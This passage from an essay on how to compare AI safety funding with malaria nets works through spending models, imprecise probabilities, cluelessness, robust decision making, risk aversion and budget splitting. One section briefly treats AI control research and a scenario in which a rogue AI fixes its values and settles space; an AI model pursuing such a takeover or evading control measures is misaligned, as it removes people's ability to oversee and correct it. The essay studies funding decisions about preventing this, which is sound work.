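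The shape of the risk function matters most for small budgets. Jones sets the curve using an assumption about what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve, which also determines what the first billion dollars achieves. Nobody has experience of spending on either scale, but if researchers fund the best projects first, the first billion could do far more good than the curve implies. A shortcut in the paper allows for this by assuming that raising spending by 1% always lowers the risk by at least a ten-thousandth of its current level, however little people have spent so far. This gives an answer of 1.8% of GDP. With ten years of cost, the answer falls to about 0.2%, or $56 billion a year, which is still far more than the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

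The correction removes the support for spending several percent of GDP if the risk is 1%, but it does not show that current spending is too high.

### Whether $10 million is the right value

The $10 million comes from decisions about ordinary dangers, such as how much extra employers have to pay people to do risky work. The economist Judith Chevalier doubts that it describes what societies will pay to prevent extinction. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) uses asteroid defence as a comparison. An asteroid could also kill everyone, and no country could protect only itself from one.

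The United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. Chevalier rounds the total up to $3 billion and guesses that this work halved the danger, cutting the chance that an asteroid wipes out the American population within ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,100 expected lives, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's corresponding figure, after allowing for the ten-year delay, is $7.5 million. At $0.75 million, a tenth of Jones's value, the best amount of AI spending is zero even in the uncorrected model.

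This comparison is better evidence of what governments do than of what they should do. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all, so the low spending may reflect how badly people judge small probabilities. Chevalier accepts Jones's central conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI. But if other countries benefit from American safety work without paying for it, each has a reason to leave the spending to others. Chevalier adds that if America slows its AI development, some countries might respond by taking more risks, which would undo part of the reduction in risk.

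The model also leaves out the benefits lost when safety measures slow AI development. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how fast companies develop AI, while Jones treats safety spending and AI development as separate choices. In earlier work, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. The answer was about 33% if people value extra consumption highly even when they are rich, and 2% or less if they value it about as Jones assumes in the spending model. If AI also halved death rates, accepting a risk of about 25% could be worthwhile even for people in the second group. If a safety measure delayed such medical advances, the loss could therefore be much larger than the measure's budget.

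### A government case for a smaller budget

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a conclusion similar to Jones's by a different method. They start with a specific list of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and ask whether it passes the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use. They estimate that the whole list would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, or about 0.13% of GDP a year.

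They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. They assume that the measures would lower the combined risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the reduction lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The calculation treats the government as paying everything now and all the benefits as coming after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefits are worth $646 billion, compared with a cost of $400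 billion.

Around 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test even without counting future generations or foreigners.

Several of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. The pair consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the reduction. With that estimate, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But if the government values a year of healthy life at $100,000, a common type of threshold in medicine, the cautious case yields only $412 billion in benefits and barely passes, and at $50,000 it fails.

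The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is an unverifiable parameter, and the argument for it is brief. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the available evidence about our own, and judge it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The switching value is 0.062 percentage points, so the cautious case fails if the true reduction is 40% lower. It also fails if the measures remove the same fraction of the total risk but that risk is below about 1.15% per decade instead of 1.85%.

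The more important point for AI is that Shulman and Thornley's case hardly depends on it. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, about 3% of the costs they list, so the list as a whole would pass or fail almost regardless of whether AI safety research works. Nearly all the other spending goes to preventing pandemics, which they justify separately. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. That argument relies on a type of event that has already happened.

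The AI budget, tested separately, has to reduce risk only slightly to justify its cost. At the cautious values, removing one basis point of risk is worth about $65 billion to the United States, so spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.15 basis points. If the AI risk is about 1% per decade, as Ord's estimate implies, that is 0.15% of the risk. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05% per decade, it is about 3%, which is much harder to achieve but still possible.

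Jones's baseline of 15.8% of GDP would be about $4.9 trillion a year, almost 5,000 times the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI. A government could therefore accept the smaller budget and reject the larger one without changing its estimate of the risk or the value it places on a life, as long as it expects the first few billion dollars to achieve more per dollar than the next few trillion.

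## Choosing when plausible inputs disagree

Sometimes the plausible range for an input includes its switching value, and nobody can narrow the range before the funding decision is due. For example, a donor choosing between the $100 million AI programme and malaria nets might accept a baseline risk of 5% and count the 8 billion people now alive. After weighing how safety work can help and how it can backfire, the donor can say only that the expected f lies between −0.02% and 0.1%. Funding the programme then saves between −80,000 and 400,000 lives in expectation, where a negative number means extra deaths, while the nets save 20,000. The switching value of f is 0.005%, so some plausible values favour the programme and others favour the nets.

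### One best guess

The standard advice in decision theory is to assign a single probability to each possibility and choose the option with the highest expected value. A donor with no reason to favour any part of the range might use its midpoint, 0.04%. At that value, the programme saves an expected 160,000 lives, eight times as many as the nets.

The main argument for doing this is that the donor has to do something with the money. Anyone who chooses the nets acts as though f is below 0.005% on average, and a donor who writes that number down gives other people something to challenge. The exact guess may also matter less than it seems, because if only the two ends of the range were possible, the nets would do better only if the donor gave the low end a probability of more than 79%.

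The objection to using the midpoint is that the evidence doesn't favor it, or any other value. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar objection to estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Before assigning a probability to a one-off event, people have to decide what kind of event it is. Extinction caused by AI could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each classification suggests a different probability. *Not Even Wrong* concludes that such a probability is either a rough heuristic, which people should keep out of expected value calculations, or a serious input to policy, which has to meet the standards for such inputs.

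That choice is too stark. A rough number is good enough when the decision hardly depends on its exact value, as when a donor needs to know only whether p is above 0.25%. But the objection is strong when the range includes the switching value, because the decision then depends on the part of the number that the donor made up.

### Keeping the whole range

Some philosophers think that when the evidence doesn't single out one probability, the donor should use a set of them, known as imprecise probabilities. The donor then calculates an expected value for every probability in the set.

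This need not prevent a decision. If the expected f lay between 0.01% and 0.1%, the programme would save at least 40,000 lives under every probability in the set, twice as many as the nets, and the donor could fund it without a best guess. When the range includes the switching value, the donor needs a further rule, and the usual rules give different answers.

| Rule | Programme | Nets | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
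| Average at the midpoint | 160,000 lives | 20,000 lives | Programme |
| Best worst case | −80,000 lives | 20,000 lives | Nets |
| Smallest possible regret | 100,000 lives | 380,000 lives | Programme |
| Reject only what is worse on every plausible probability | Better on some | Better on others | Either |

Regret is the gap between what the donor's choice achieves and what the better choice would have achieved. If the donor funds the programme and f is −0.02%, the programme causes 80,000 extra deaths, whereas the nets would have saved 20,000 people, so the regret is 100,000 lives. If the donor buys nets and f is 0.1%, the regret is 380,000 lives.

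Two of the four rules favour the programme, but not independently. With only two options and one uncertain input, minimising regret amounts to checking whether the midpoint of the range is above the switching value. Both rules would switch to the nets if the low end of the range fell below −0.09%.

The worst-case rule ignores the top of the range, so a donor who follows it would choose the nets even if f could be as high as 10%. This gives great power to whoever sets the range, because one more pessimist can decide the choice by lowering the bottom. Minimising regret is open to the opposite pressure, since an optimist can raise the top until funding the programme is the only way to avoid a huge regret.

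The donor can also split the money. If effects are proportional to spending, giving about $79 million to the programme and $21 million to the nets limits the regret to about 79,000 lives, less than funding either one alone. A donor more worried about doing harm could give $20 million to the programme and $80 million to the nets. The expected result would then range from zero to 96,000 lives saved.

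The last rule in the table, which philosophers call maximality, is the most faithful to the idea of an imprecise probability because it never favours one part of the set over another, but it also gives the least help. Suppose a sponsor offers to improve the nets so that they save 21,000 people instead of 20,000. A donor who used a single probability and was indifferent between the nets and the programme would now choose the improved nets. Under maximality the donor may still choose either, because the programme is still better on some probabilities and worse on others.

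A well-known objection is that such a donor can give up lives and gain nothing in return. Suppose the donor starts with the programme plus a small health grant that is certain to save 1,000 people. Maximality permits the donor to swap both for the nets alone, and then to swap the nets for the programme alone. The donor ends up with the same programme and 1,000 fewer people saved. The donor can avoid this by remembering earlier choices and refusing the second swap, but then the past affects a choice about future lives.

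### Cluelessness

The example treats the nets' benefit as known, but the 20,000 lives saved are only the immediate effect. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about later effects. Helping someone across a road alters the traffic and so, eventually, who meets whom and which children are born. There is no reason to expect those effects to be good rather than bad, so one can set them aside. The later effects of saving children from malaria are harder to set aside, because there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones. Saving the children may change population growth, incomes and politics, and any of these changes could make the distant future better or worse. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

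Another philosopher, Andreas Mogensen, combined this worry with imprecise probabilities and maximality. He argued that, on plausible assumptions about the evidence, people who care equally about everyone, present and future, are not required to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Most people would take that as a sign that one of the assumptions is wrong, but it isn't obvious which.

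Anthony DiGiovanni has pushed the argument further since 2025. As DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets it out, the argument has three premises:

- An impartial altruist who prefers one action to another needs a reason to think that its total consequences are better.
- If people understand those consequences only in coarse outline, the expected values are too imprecise to compare.
- People's understanding of the total consequences of any real action is that coarse, partly because many of the consequences have never occurred to anyone.

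Impartial altruism therefore gives nobody a reason to favor either AI safety or malaria nets over the other. Honesty, compassion and other values can still guide a choice, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, the third post in the series, applies this to research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have bad goals. DiGiovanni (2025) divides the future into four cases: a rogue AI fixes its values in place and settles space, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens. DiGiovanni calls the inputs "wild guesses". Control work might change the chance of the rogue AI future by −2 to +1 percentage points. The rogue AI future is worth between 0 and 1 on an arbitrary scale, and the benevolent human future is worth between 0.2 and 2.

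Suppose control work succeeds and cuts the probability of the rogue AI future by 2 percentage points. Half of that probability shifts to the benevolent human future, and most of the rest to futures worth nothing. If the rogue AI future is worth 0.7 and the benevolent human one 2, the work adds 0.0058 to the expected value of the future. If the benevolent human future is worth only 0.2, the work subtracts 0.0122. On these numbers, preventing an AI takeover does good only if benevolent humans would make a future at least about twice as valuable as the AI would.

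A donor who counts only people now alive can leave the value of a distant AI civilisation out of the estimate, but the doubts about what control work would do remain. DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies that adopt control measures might become complacent, or that the research might speed up AI. In another of the post's combinations, a small gain becomes a loss when the effect on the rogue AI future changes from half a point less to half a point more.

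Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, think no reasonable set of probabilities is this wide. They doubt that a reasonable set would include any probability on which work on AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100. For the $100 million programme, that floor would be 1,000 lives. It would rule out the expected deaths at the bottom of the donor's range, but it is only a twentieth of what the nets save, so the floor alone would not settle the choice between the programme and the nets.

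### Replies to cluelessness

One objection is that the argument would also cast doubt on everyday choices such as eating a sandwich, since nobody can list every way that might go wrong. DiGiovanni answers that imprecision is harmless when every reasonable way of filling in the details leads to the same choice. People know how food affects the body and have eaten many sandwiches safely, while nobody has a comparable understanding of the far future or a record of improving it. Critics respond that unawareness is by definition outside anyone's model, so nobody can show that sandwiches involve less of it. They are right that this can't be proved, but a long record of eating sandwiches safely is still some evidence. Their response does show that the two cases differ in degree, so the argument needs unawareness about the far future to exceed some threshold.

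Others say that unknown effects should cancel out because nobody knows their direction. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing the direction is different from knowing that the two sides are equal. If advocates for the welfare of digital minds realise that their campaign could help a hostile AI win public sympathy, they have learned something about the considerations they may still be missing. It would be odd if the remaining unknowns stayed exactly balanced after every such discovery. Still, a rough balance may be enough when the known effects are large. For the donor in the example, the unknown effects would have to be small compared with the difference of 140,000 lives between the programme's midpoint and the nets. The dispute is about whether anyone can justify assuming they are.

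A third group argues that people should follow their sense of which action is better if it is even slightly more reliable than chance. DiGiovanni replies that the evidence for such reliability comes from forecasts about the near future, and that intuitions about the far future may reflect which ideas happen to interest the people having them. *A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that all sides share a problem, since a consequentialist may lack a fully specified way to decide even without unawareness, for instance because the evidence doesn't determine which probabilities to start from. It then defends choosing by a heuristic of simplicity.

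Where the argument fails affects what a donor should do. A donor who thinks they can legitimately set aside consequences nobody can judge should lean towards causes with clear near-term effects, such as malaria nets. One who thinks a best guess has to include every consequence should look for projects that still seem good after accounting for as many strange side effects as possible. Someone who accepts most of the argument might save the money until more is known, though saving it also has consequences nobody has thought of.

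### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

Planners outside philosophy have faced the same problem. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for cases where people can't agree on probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails, instead of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it.

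Decision-makers first set out their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, varying the assumptions each run, and search the results for the combinations of conditions that make the plan fail. Finally, everyone compares ways of repairing the plan. The group can repeat the process until it settles on a plan.

A water agency in Southern California had a 25-year plan that did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases. It failed in about 120, meaning that costs were at least 20% above the original estimate. Three of the six uncertain inputs mattered, and only in combination: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of it reaching underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Reviewing the same plan every five years, and acting if a gap opened between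 supply and demand, reduced the failures to about 30. The agency adopted a version with some extra early investment, which failed in 25 cases and which even residents who doubted climate change could support.

RAND's study of terrorism insurance is closer to the AI case, because one of its inputs was unverifiable. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee to insurers, and wanted to know if this would save taxpayers money. That depended on how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners after a large attack. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed it would pay nothing, and estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 inputs and found that the guarantee would save money at almost any other level of compensation. Congress therefore only had to judge whether compensation was likely to be zero, without predicting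 the amount.

The donor can run a small version of this search by varying p from 0.5% to 50% and f from −0.02% to 0.1%. The programme fails, meaning it does worse than the nets, when p × f is below 0.0000025. To avoid failing, it needs an f of at least 0.05% if p is 0.5%, 0.005% if p is 5%, and 0.0005% if p is 50%. So if p is about 5% or more, the programme fails only if it does almost nothing or does harm. A donor who believes p is that high should stop arguing about its exact value and ask how to make harm less likely, perhaps by paying in stages and stopping if companies use the research mainly to release more dangerous models sooner.

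The method has limits. Failing in 120 of 200 cases doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure, because the cases are not equally likely, so someone still has to decide how much a rare failure matters. And while the water agency could measure its supply every five years and adjust its plan, a funder can't measure the risk of an AI catastrophe.

For AI policy, the method has mostly been proposed rather than carried out. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in nearly all of them, either because they are sturdy or because they are easy to change. *Rebooting AI Governance* recommends similar tools, partly because AI governance has to deal with technology and society as one system. The hard part would be building a model that links a policy or a grant to the chance of catastrophe, since AI has no equivalent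 of the hydrology that the water agency could rely on.

### Disliking risk

Two donors who agree on the probabilities can still choose differently because they feel differently about risk. Suppose one option has a 99% chance of saving 10 people and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The first saves 9.9 people in expectation and the second saves 12, but many people would choose the first.

Laura Duffy's 2023 study for Rethink Priorities distinguishes three attitudes that people often confuse. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes gives extra weight to the worst possible states of the world, whoever causes them. Someone who wants to avoid making no difference gives extra weight to the possibility that their own money achieves nothing or does harm. The third attitude, which economists call ambiguity aversion, is a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities.

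Duffy applied these attitudes to existential risk projects in general, without singling out AI safety. A "risky" project has a larger expected effect but is more likely to do nothing or backfire. The table scores each option's value per $1,000 in powers of ten, at moderate levels of aversion to the worst outcomes and to making no difference, and at a higher level of ambiguity aversion. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, and −3 means a loss of more than 1,000. Units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

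| Option | Expected value | Avoiding the worst | Avoiding the worst and unknown probabilities | Avoiding making no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, effect lasts 10,000 to 100,000 years | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Safer project, same duration | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Risky project, effect lasts 100 to 1,000 years | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Safer project, same duration | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
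| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes still ranks the long-lasting risky project first. If the effects last only centuries, cage-free campaigns rank first, because billions of hens may already be living in one of the states this donor wants to prevent. If the donor also strongly dislikes unknown probabilities, both risky projects rank below doing nothing, while the safer ones still rank above it. A donor who hates making no difference should reject all four projects and fund cage-free campaigns, or bed nets if hens don't count.

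A little aversion is enough to produce that last result. Someone who maximises expected value would give up the certainty of saving 10 people for any chance above 1% of saving 1,000. Under one of Duffy's models, a donor who demands a chance of at least 3% should already reject every existential risk project in the study.

That model counts a project as making a difference only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In another model, lowering the probability of a catastrophe is valuable in itself, and the safer projects keep scores of 2 and 4 even at a high level of aversion. In the running example, the programme has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, so it almost certainly makes no difference under the first model's definition. A funder who paid for a thousand such programmes, each removing 0.1% of the remaining risk, would have about a 3.2% chance.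 The same work can therefore look pointless to each of a thousand donors but acceptable to one funder. This is a reason to distrust this aversion as a guide to what the world needs, even if it describes how people feel about their own money.

The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, who developed one of these models with Duffy, speculated about how a few kinds of AI work might fare under all three attitudes. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, tentatively rated governance and the testing of AI models as fairly safe. Clatterbuck considered a pause in AI development riskier, because less scrupulous developers might get ahead, and rated building more capable AI agents worst. The rating of governance conflicts with Luke Muehlhauser's experience that most governance ideas were as likely to do harm as good. Clatterbuck also pointed out that extinction may not be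 the worst outcome. A donor who fears a lasting AI dictatorship more than extinction could reject a project that raises the chances of both survival and such a regime.

### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

If we choose by expected value, even a tiny probability can decide the choice, provided that the payoff is large enough. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* gives the example of microscopic particles. If there is a slight chance that they can feel, they are so numerous that we could be required to devote everything to their welfare. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many who otherwise accept expected value think it shows that the reasoning has gone wrong.

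How much this threatens the case for AI safety depends on V. If V is only the 8 billion people now alive, a $100 million programme needs at least a 1 in 400,000 chance of saving everyone to match the nets. A programme with a smaller chance does less expected good than the nets, so the comparison isn't fanatical. If V is Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, the required chance falls to 1 in 500 billion. The objection therefore applies mainly to arguments that depend on an enormous future, including the one-in-a-million futures in Tarsney's models.

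The simplest remedy is to ignore any probability below a fixed threshold, but the result then depends on how the action is divided. With a threshold of one in a million, the programme passes because its chance is 1 in 20,000. If its effect is proportional to its funding, a donor who contributes $2.1 million also passes, but one who contributes $1.9 million does not, so the programme could lose all its funding if it relied on smaller donors. People don't usually reason this way about other shared efforts. For example, pilots rehearse for engine failure although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours.

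It may be better to ask where a small probability comes from. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from observations, so even a very small chance can justify spending. The 1 in 20,000 in the running example is larger than many risks that people insure against, but it is the product of two judgements that could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more. This was Clatterbuck's main worry after the research on risk, which showed how much the value of existential risk work depended on whether a chance was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in a billion.

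### Uncertainty as a reason for caution

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that uncertainty supports acting on AI risk. His premises are that superintelligent AI will arrive at some point, that nobody can reasonably put the chance of it arriving within five years below 1%, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that this near-term risk calls for urgent research and precautions, even if the true danger turns out to be small.

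A commenter objected that superintelligence is very unlikely in any particular decade. Chappell gave a good answer about p, replying that it is much more likely in some decades than others, especially when AI has already surprised almost everyone and many experts expect more surprises. The commenter also argued that AI safety already gets plenty of attention and that most safety research has no measurable effect on the risk. Chappell did not know enough about the research to respond.

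The gap matters because the donor in the example already accepts a p of 5% and is unsure about f. Uncertainty about whether a danger exists may be a reason for precautions, but the donor doubts whether the precaution works or makes things worse, which is no reason to fund it. Chappell's argument is stronger as a case for research. If the two ends of the donor's range were equally likely, learning which was right would raise the expected number of lives saved from 160,000 to 210,000. No study can reveal that much, but a partial answer could still provide a useful share of the 50,000-life gain.

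### Splitting the budget

A funder can also split its money among several views instead of choosing one. Coefficient Giving has done this since it was called Open Philanthropy, and calls it worldview diversification. By its usage, a worldview is a set of assumptions about whose welfare counts, what kind of evidence to trust and how change happens. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four that guide its work: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a view that extends moral concern to animals.

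Coefficient Giving acknowledges the case against splitting its money between worldviews. Investors diversify partly to avoid bankruptcy, which has no philanthropic equivalent, so a funder could put everything behind its best guess. But Coefficient Giving responds that there may be no neutral way to compare the goods that different worldviews value, such as present-day bonds between people and total welfare over millions of years. It therefore divides money largely according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard. It calls this a controversial position in philosophy.

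A less controversial reason to split funding is that the best opportunities under each worldview run out. A funder with hundreds of millions of dollars may do more good by taking the best grants from several areas than by funding progressively weaker ones in a single area. This applies even to someone who maximises expected value, but it is a weak reason for small donors to split, and Coefficient Giving agrees that they may do better to concentrate on one area. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving* argues that either a dislike of risk or a dislike of unknown probabilities can justify dividing a donation between several charities. Those reasons could apply to small donors too.

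A funder who splits the budget still has to compare causes, though the split can hide the comparison. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) points out that if each side negotiates for its share, the result implies values that depend on who bargained hardest. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the margin of AI safety over malaria nets is 20 to 1 for the first $100 million and halves with each further $100 million. A funder who stops after $300 million gives up 2.5 expected lives from AI safety for every life it saves with nets. If the AI team wins another $100 million in the next round, that rate falls to 1.25, although nobody has changed their mind about what a life is worth. This may not trouble a funder who thinks worldviews have no common scale, but it should trouble one who accepts a common scale and finds the numbers hard to estimate. The second funder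 would probably do better to write down a rough exchange rate and check whether the grants fit it.

Even within Coefficient Giving, people disagree about how far to apply worldview diversification. When the organization raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, Alexander Berger saw GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modestly valuable way to diversify. Otis Reid thought the ordinary cost-effectiveness comparison already captured their advantages.

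Coefficient Giving also hedges within AI safety, over when transformative AI will arrive. One team plans for its arrival within the next few years, while others divide the work by subject and plan for a range of arrival dates. This kind of diversification is easier to defend, because a project that produces results in three years and one that takes twenty can aim at the same goal. People will also eventually learn the date, and the funder can then move money from one set of projects to the other.

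Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive favors spending global health money sooner. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health aid. The likelier and nearer that is, the stronger the reason to spend a fixed health budget soon. AI was only a secondary reason for Coefficient Giving to give more in 2026. The main reason was that it expected more money to be available later, both from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation and from other donors. Berger and Reid agreed on spending faster without having to settle their disagreement about AI timelines.

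## Comparisons that do not need the unverifiable inputs

Many grantmakers work for an organisation that has already set a budget for AI safety, and they only decide which projects to fund. That decision can be much easier than choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, because p and V often drop out of it.

Suppose a grantmaker can fund an interpretability programme that costs $10 million and removes 0.02% of the risk of an AI catastrophe, or a programme on monitoring AI systems that costs $4 million and removes 0.01%. Suppose also that each could use more money equally well. Dividing the lives that the monitoring programme saves per dollar by the lives that the interpretability programme saves per dollar gives

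(p × 0.01% × V / $4 million) / (p × 0.02% × V / $10 million) = 1.25

p and V cancel. With p at 5% and 8 billion lives at stake, the monitoring programme costs $100 per life saved and the interpretability programme $125. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the costs rise to about $1,320 and $1,640, but the monitoring programme is still 25% better.

The grantmaker still has to compare the two values of f, which nobody can measure, but now only their ratio matters. The interpretability programme costs 2.5 times as much, so it is the better choice only if it removes more than 2.5 times as much risk. Someone who knows both teams might have a view on that without knowing how much risk either would remove in absolute terms. If the grantmaker is ten times too optimistic about safety research in general, both estimates are too high by the same factor and the ratio stays the same.

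### When p and V come back

The inputs cancel only if both projects act on the same risk in the same circumstances. Consider two projects of equal cost. Extra safety testing at AI companies would remove 0.03% of the risk if transformative AI arrives by 2030, and 0.01% if it arrives later. A course for university students would remove 0.004% if it arrives by 2030 and 0.03% if it arrives later, since most students need years to become researchers. If s is the probability of early arrival, and the risk and the stakes are the same either way, testing is better when

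s × 0.03 + (1 − s) × 0.01 > s × 0.004 + (1 − s) × 0.03

This is true if s is above 43%. A grantmaker should fund the course if they put the chance of early arrival at 30%, and the testing if they put it at 60%.

The threshold moves if the risk or the stakes depend on when AI arrives.

| Assumption | Testing is better if the chance of early arrival is above |
|---|---|
| Same risk and stakes either way | 43% |
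| Risk twice as high if AI arrives early | 28% |
| Risk twice as high if early, stakes 40% higher if late | 35% |
| Risk five times as high if early, same stakes | 13% |

The factor of five comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which put the risk at 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. Only the ratios matter here, so doubling both risks would leave every threshold in the table unchanged.

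The 40% is the middle of a range in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The paper gives two estimates, one from each author, of the chance of a nearly ideal future if humanity avoids an AI takeover. One is 21% if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027 and 27% if that happens by 2035. The other is 4.4% and 6.8%. The estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, but both authors think the future is worth about 30% to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027. Their main reason is that a sudden, early transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power.

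The agreement is encouraging, but the pair warn that they could easily have ranked the options the other way on a different day. A donor who counts only people now alive can ignore the adjustment, because about 8 billion lives are at stake either way.

*Timelines to what?* describes a similar reversal for someone deciding whether to take a master's degree before starting work in AI safety. The degree looks worthwhile until one also accounts for how much a person can achieve in each period. With that adjustment, 44% of the total importance falls before 2029, and starting at once with less training is better. If studying meant achieving nothing before 2029, the degree would have to make the person 79% more effective afterwards to break even.

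The difficulty of alignment can also change how projects rank. Suppose alignment has a 20% chance of being hard, which would make the risk 21%, and an 80% chance of being easy, which would make the risk 1%. The overall risk is 5%, and 84% of it comes from the hard case. A project that removes 0.03% of the risk only if alignment is hard does more good than one that removes 0.1% only if alignment is easy. The order reverses if the chance that alignment is hard is below about 14%.

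Work to prevent misuse, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, addresses a different risk from work to prevent loss of control, so the grantmaker has to judge which risk is larger. The stakes may also differ. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would take a tenth as many present lives as extinction, but it could matter thousands of times less to someone who counts future generations, because the survivors could rebuild.

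Some research may also protect for longer than other research. If half of the risk comes after 2050, as in the panel's rapid scenario, a technique that is obsolete by then must remove twice as large a share of the earlier risk to prevent as much risk overall as research that keeps working until 2100.

Ratios become misleading when a project might do harm. A project with twice the effect of another is the better choice if both reduce the risk. If both increase the risk, it is the worse choice, and spending nothing is better than funding either.

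### Counting research years

If two projects produce the same kind of research, a grantmaker can also compare them without estimating how much each year of that research reduces the risk, which nobody can check. The grantmaker can instead compare an intermediate measure, such as the amount of research each project produces.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned models of this kind for programmes that bring people into the field. The models include *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) and a companion model for student programmes. Their unit, the quality-adjusted research year, is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make AI models withstand inputs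 designed to fool them.

For each participant, the models calculate

role × ability × career total of (time on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist. A programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it.

In CAIS's simplest example, a $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates who would otherwise do nothing relevant to safety. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, so the expected output per student is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years. For ten students that is 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million. The table shows the results after all the adjustments for actual programmes and, for comparison, two hypothetical grants. NeurIPS is a leading AI conference.

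| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One excellent scientist for a year (hypothetical) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
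| One excellent PhD student for five years (hypothetical) | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

In the model, the social event is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. One reader calculated from the code that the event adds roughly half a research year per attendee, which seemed surprisingly high. CAIS had counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. It estimated changes in people's research by asking practitioners what they believed, and acknowledged that this was not a robust method for such an important input.

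That input, the relevance of a research topic, has the largest effect on the results. CAIS calculated that a programme's estimated benefit could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of it. Relevance is how much more good an hour of work on one topic does than an hour on another, so it brings part of f back into the estimate. It cancels out of a comparison between programmes only when they lead people to the same topics.

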